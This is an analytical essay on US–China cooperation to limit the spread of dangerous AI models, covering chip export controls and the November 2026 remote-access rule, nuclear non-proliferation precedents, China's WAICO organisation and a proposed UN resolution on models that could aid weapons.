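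Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, makes a lead in AI harder to keep. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model, to make much smaller models better at reasoning. A developer can also distill a competitor's model, which takes far less computing power than training a leading model from scratch. Followers still need a better model to imitate, so distillation helps them catch up but will not usually put them ahead.

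Non-proliferation is more fragile for AI than for nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts as a success even though a few states stayed outside it and built bombs, but a single published AI model could supply every terrorist group at once. Suppose three developers can make a dangerous model and each has an independent 95% chance of keeping it closed. The chance that all three do so is 86%. With ten developers, it falls to 60%.

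There are still few enough developers for Washington and Beijing to limit how far dangerous AI spreads, because their companies produce most of the models that could spread. But a ban on publishing dangerous models would require China to give up more. Leading American companies already keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies win users abroad by giving theirs away. Beijing would lose influence, so it would probably ask for something substantial in return, most likely chips.

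### Asking for help from the country under embargo

A month after Kissinger and Allison's article appeared, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist published *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023). The article argued that Washington was unlikely to persuade Beijing to help keep AI from spreading while it enforced export controls meant to keep AI chips from China. It distinguished two meanings of "containment", holding back a rival and holding back a danger, and noted that only the second needs China's cooperation.

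The Cold War suggests that a government can restrict a rival's access to technology while working with it to stop the spread of weapons. From 1949 the United States and its allies ran a committee called CoCom that kept advanced technology, including computers, from the Soviet bloc, yet the Soviet Union still helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and CoCom could not change that. American chip controls, by contrast, are meant to hold China back in the same technology that the two countries would be asking others to renounce.

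China has also been the third country that a superpower wanted to keep from getting the bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and China tested a bomb the following year. Beijing denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower monopoly and did not join until 1992. Chinese officials therefore have historical reasons to suspect that non-proliferation means holding China back.

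### The chip rule of November 2026

American policy has not been consistent. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip, which is powerful but not its best, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to Bessent's remarks in The Straits Times. He said China had ordered few because it was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind.

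Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently also rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a rule due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

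Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", with linked data centres counted together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 more advanced ones.

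The threshold is low enough that the rule covers many customers who could not train a frontier model. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days, but would need more than ten years for one of 10²⁶. A higher threshold would have been easier to evade by renting from several unconnected providers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may keep using rented chips for their recommendation systems.

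The US restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive a legal challenge. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Commerce Department used to advise companies that its export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill to extend its authority, which suggests it once thought it needed new legislation.

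### The case for the controls and the case against them

The American case is that if China may not buy a chip because of what it could do with it, letting China rent the same chip in Malaysia makes little sense. The Commerce Department says it wants to promote American technology for legitimate business while keeping sensitive computing power from uses that threaten national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in a statement quoted by VOA that the rule showed America was serious about closing dangerous loopholes. For those who want fewer developers near the frontier, the controls are also a form of non-proliferation.

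China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. It said Washington was stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks. In 2025, Washington warned companies around the world against using Huawei's AI chips. Beijing responded with the broader argument that this deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced technology, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. Countries without nuclear weapons made much the same argument about reactors in the 1960s.

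China's complaint about third countries is reasonable. Singapore signed an American-led declaration on secure technology supply chains on 15 November and was on the list of countries needing licences the next day. But the security argument does not depend on whether Singapore is friendly, because the chips can serve Chinese customers either way.

By a rough calculation, the rule might gain the United States about two months on Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The calculation assumes that China would lose a third of its computing power and that each doubling is worth a little over three months of progress, as past trends suggest. The real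 delay would be shorter if Chinese developers evaded the rule or made up the loss through distillation, and longer if computing power now matters more than it did.

### Chips as an obstacle or a lever

Two months has some value, but the controls also strain relations with Beijing. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council told The Business Times that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. The newspaper describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. The November rule broke Washington's side of the bargain. Xi still kept his meeting with Trump, so the controls have not so far prevented talks.

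The chip controls could also give Washington leverage, since China wants them eased. Treasury Secretary Bessent is well placed to use it, because his department leads the AI dialogue with China and, according to the Commerce Department, joined the National Security Council in directing the writing of the rule that tightened the controls. But the leverage works only if China knows what it would have to do to get the controls eased, and Washington has not publicly named a safety measure that would earn China more chips. If Chinese leaders think the controls will stay whatever they do, they have no reason to offer concessions.

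In a good trade, the United States would license more chips for Chinese data centres that accept monitoring, and would accept the same monitoring at comparable American sites. China would get more computing power, and each government would learn more about what the other was training. Beijing might well refuse, since in 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in chips sold to China. The offer is also losing value. If Chinese companies hardly order Nvidia's H200 now, they may want American chips even less once their own improve.

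Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would rather discuss chip exports in separate meetings. He told AFP that this might improve the atmosphere for AI talks, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This seems right for measures that both countries want anyway, because neither should have to make concessions to get the other's help against terrorists.

### Keeping dangerous models from private groups

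After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said that the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He evidently meant criminals and terrorists rather than all non-state actors, since private companies built the American models. In September he spoke more precisely of cyber and biological weapons capabilities.

China had taken a similar position earlier. In October 2023, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called on countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. A Chinese standards committee warned in 2025 that AI could give extremists knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

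Keeping AI from spreading is the narrowest interest the two countries share and the easiest to defend at home, but it soon raises the difficult question of how to handle open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can check its customers and block dangerous requests, which it can't do once it publishes the model. If an agreement covered only closed models, terrorists could simply download an open one.

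Washington and Beijing could instead agree that developers must test a powerful model with its safeguards removed before publishing it, because a malicious user would remove them. If the model gave substantial help in making a pandemic virus in testing, the developer could not release the weights. Most open models would pass, so China could keep giving them away. The two governments would have to agree on the tests, but neither would have to slow its most advanced research.

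### Two clubs instead of one regime

Kissinger and Allison wanted the agreement to expand from two powers to all countries with advanced AI and eventually lead to an agency like the IAEA. Beijing says it also wants a wider regime. After the Washington summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with the United States an "important pathway" for global AI governance but said the United Nations should have the central role, Yeni Şafak reports.

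China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as outside the UN system. This is in tension with Beijing's call for the UN to lead, though the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing.

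WAICO's published aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. They don't include inspections or a ban on any kind of model. Xi announced WAICO at a conference where he also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese weather warning system. These offers are more useful to a government with few AI engineers than a seat at a summit on superintelligence.

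In this respect WAICO resembles the early IAEA, which opened in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and at first mainly promoted civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA's inspections became extensive only after the treaty gave it the job of carrying them out. WAICO could conceivably develop in the same way, but it began without the United States, whereas the IAEA's founding members included both the United States and the Soviet Union.

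Trump's remarks in Shenzhen on 19 November made a change in the American position look unlikely. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He added that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, by China's account, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi that day. The two statements are compatible if he will make arrangements with Xi but not submit to an international body. That position would allow the first step of Kissinger and Allison's programme but rule out the last.

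American critics also distrust Chinese proposals because of China's trade record. NIPP argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements but uses its power to keep others from enforcing its obligations, so rules Beijing proposes would mostly bind the United States. A country's trade record is relevant evidence, but it supports careful verification at least as much as it supports having no rules.

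The United States also has a club, an initiative called Pax Silica that is meant to protect sensitive technology and supply chains. The declaration that Singapore signed is part of it, and also has the support of Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. If membership gives countries access to chips, Pax Silica could become half of a non-proliferation bargain, but China is outside it. A country that one club refuses can turn to the other, and Coe and Vaynman say the superpowers had to avoid that kind of competition.

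### Whether a deal between two would bring in the rest

Nur Laiq of New York University argues in *Want AI Regulation?* that a US–China deal should come first. Nuclear history offers her some support, since other states could amend the joint American and Soviet draft of 1967 but would have found it hard to write a treaty without either superpower. A common rule on dangerous models would also stop developers from avoiding one country's restrictions by moving to the other, which is the easiest way to escape them.

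States left out have good reason to object. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes the criticism that clubs of advanced countries can deepen global inequality. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep weapons that it denied to everyone else. Many states that did sign came to feel cheated over disarmament, and 122 of them voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it. Guterres made a similar objection in Shanghai, saying AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

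The regime may also fail if even a few countries stay out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty based partly on the nuclear one, compares a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Its members would therefore deny non-members access to the technology and try to prevent them from developing superintelligence. If the danger is that great, voluntary membership is not enough, but a regime that threatens outsiders will look even more like a cartel.

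Pressure on other countries can work without a treaty. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American concern about smuggling probably contributed to this requirement, and an agency would need this kind of information. But Malaysia would collect it to keep its access to American chips, and would have little reason to share it with Beijing.

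UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, is a better precedent than the IAEA for how the two governments could address the danger from terrorists. It requires every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from private groups. The United States proposed it, and the five permanent members settled most of the text among themselves before showing it to the other members. Pakistan and several other states complained that the Council was legislating for the whole world, though Pakistan voted for the resolution.

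Washington and Beijing could do the same with AI models that help people make such weapons. China would get the central role it wants for the UN, and the United States would keep its veto, so Trump could say nobody had imposed anything on him. Other countries would again have to accept a rule they had not written, and many would probably want chips or training in exchange for enforcing it.
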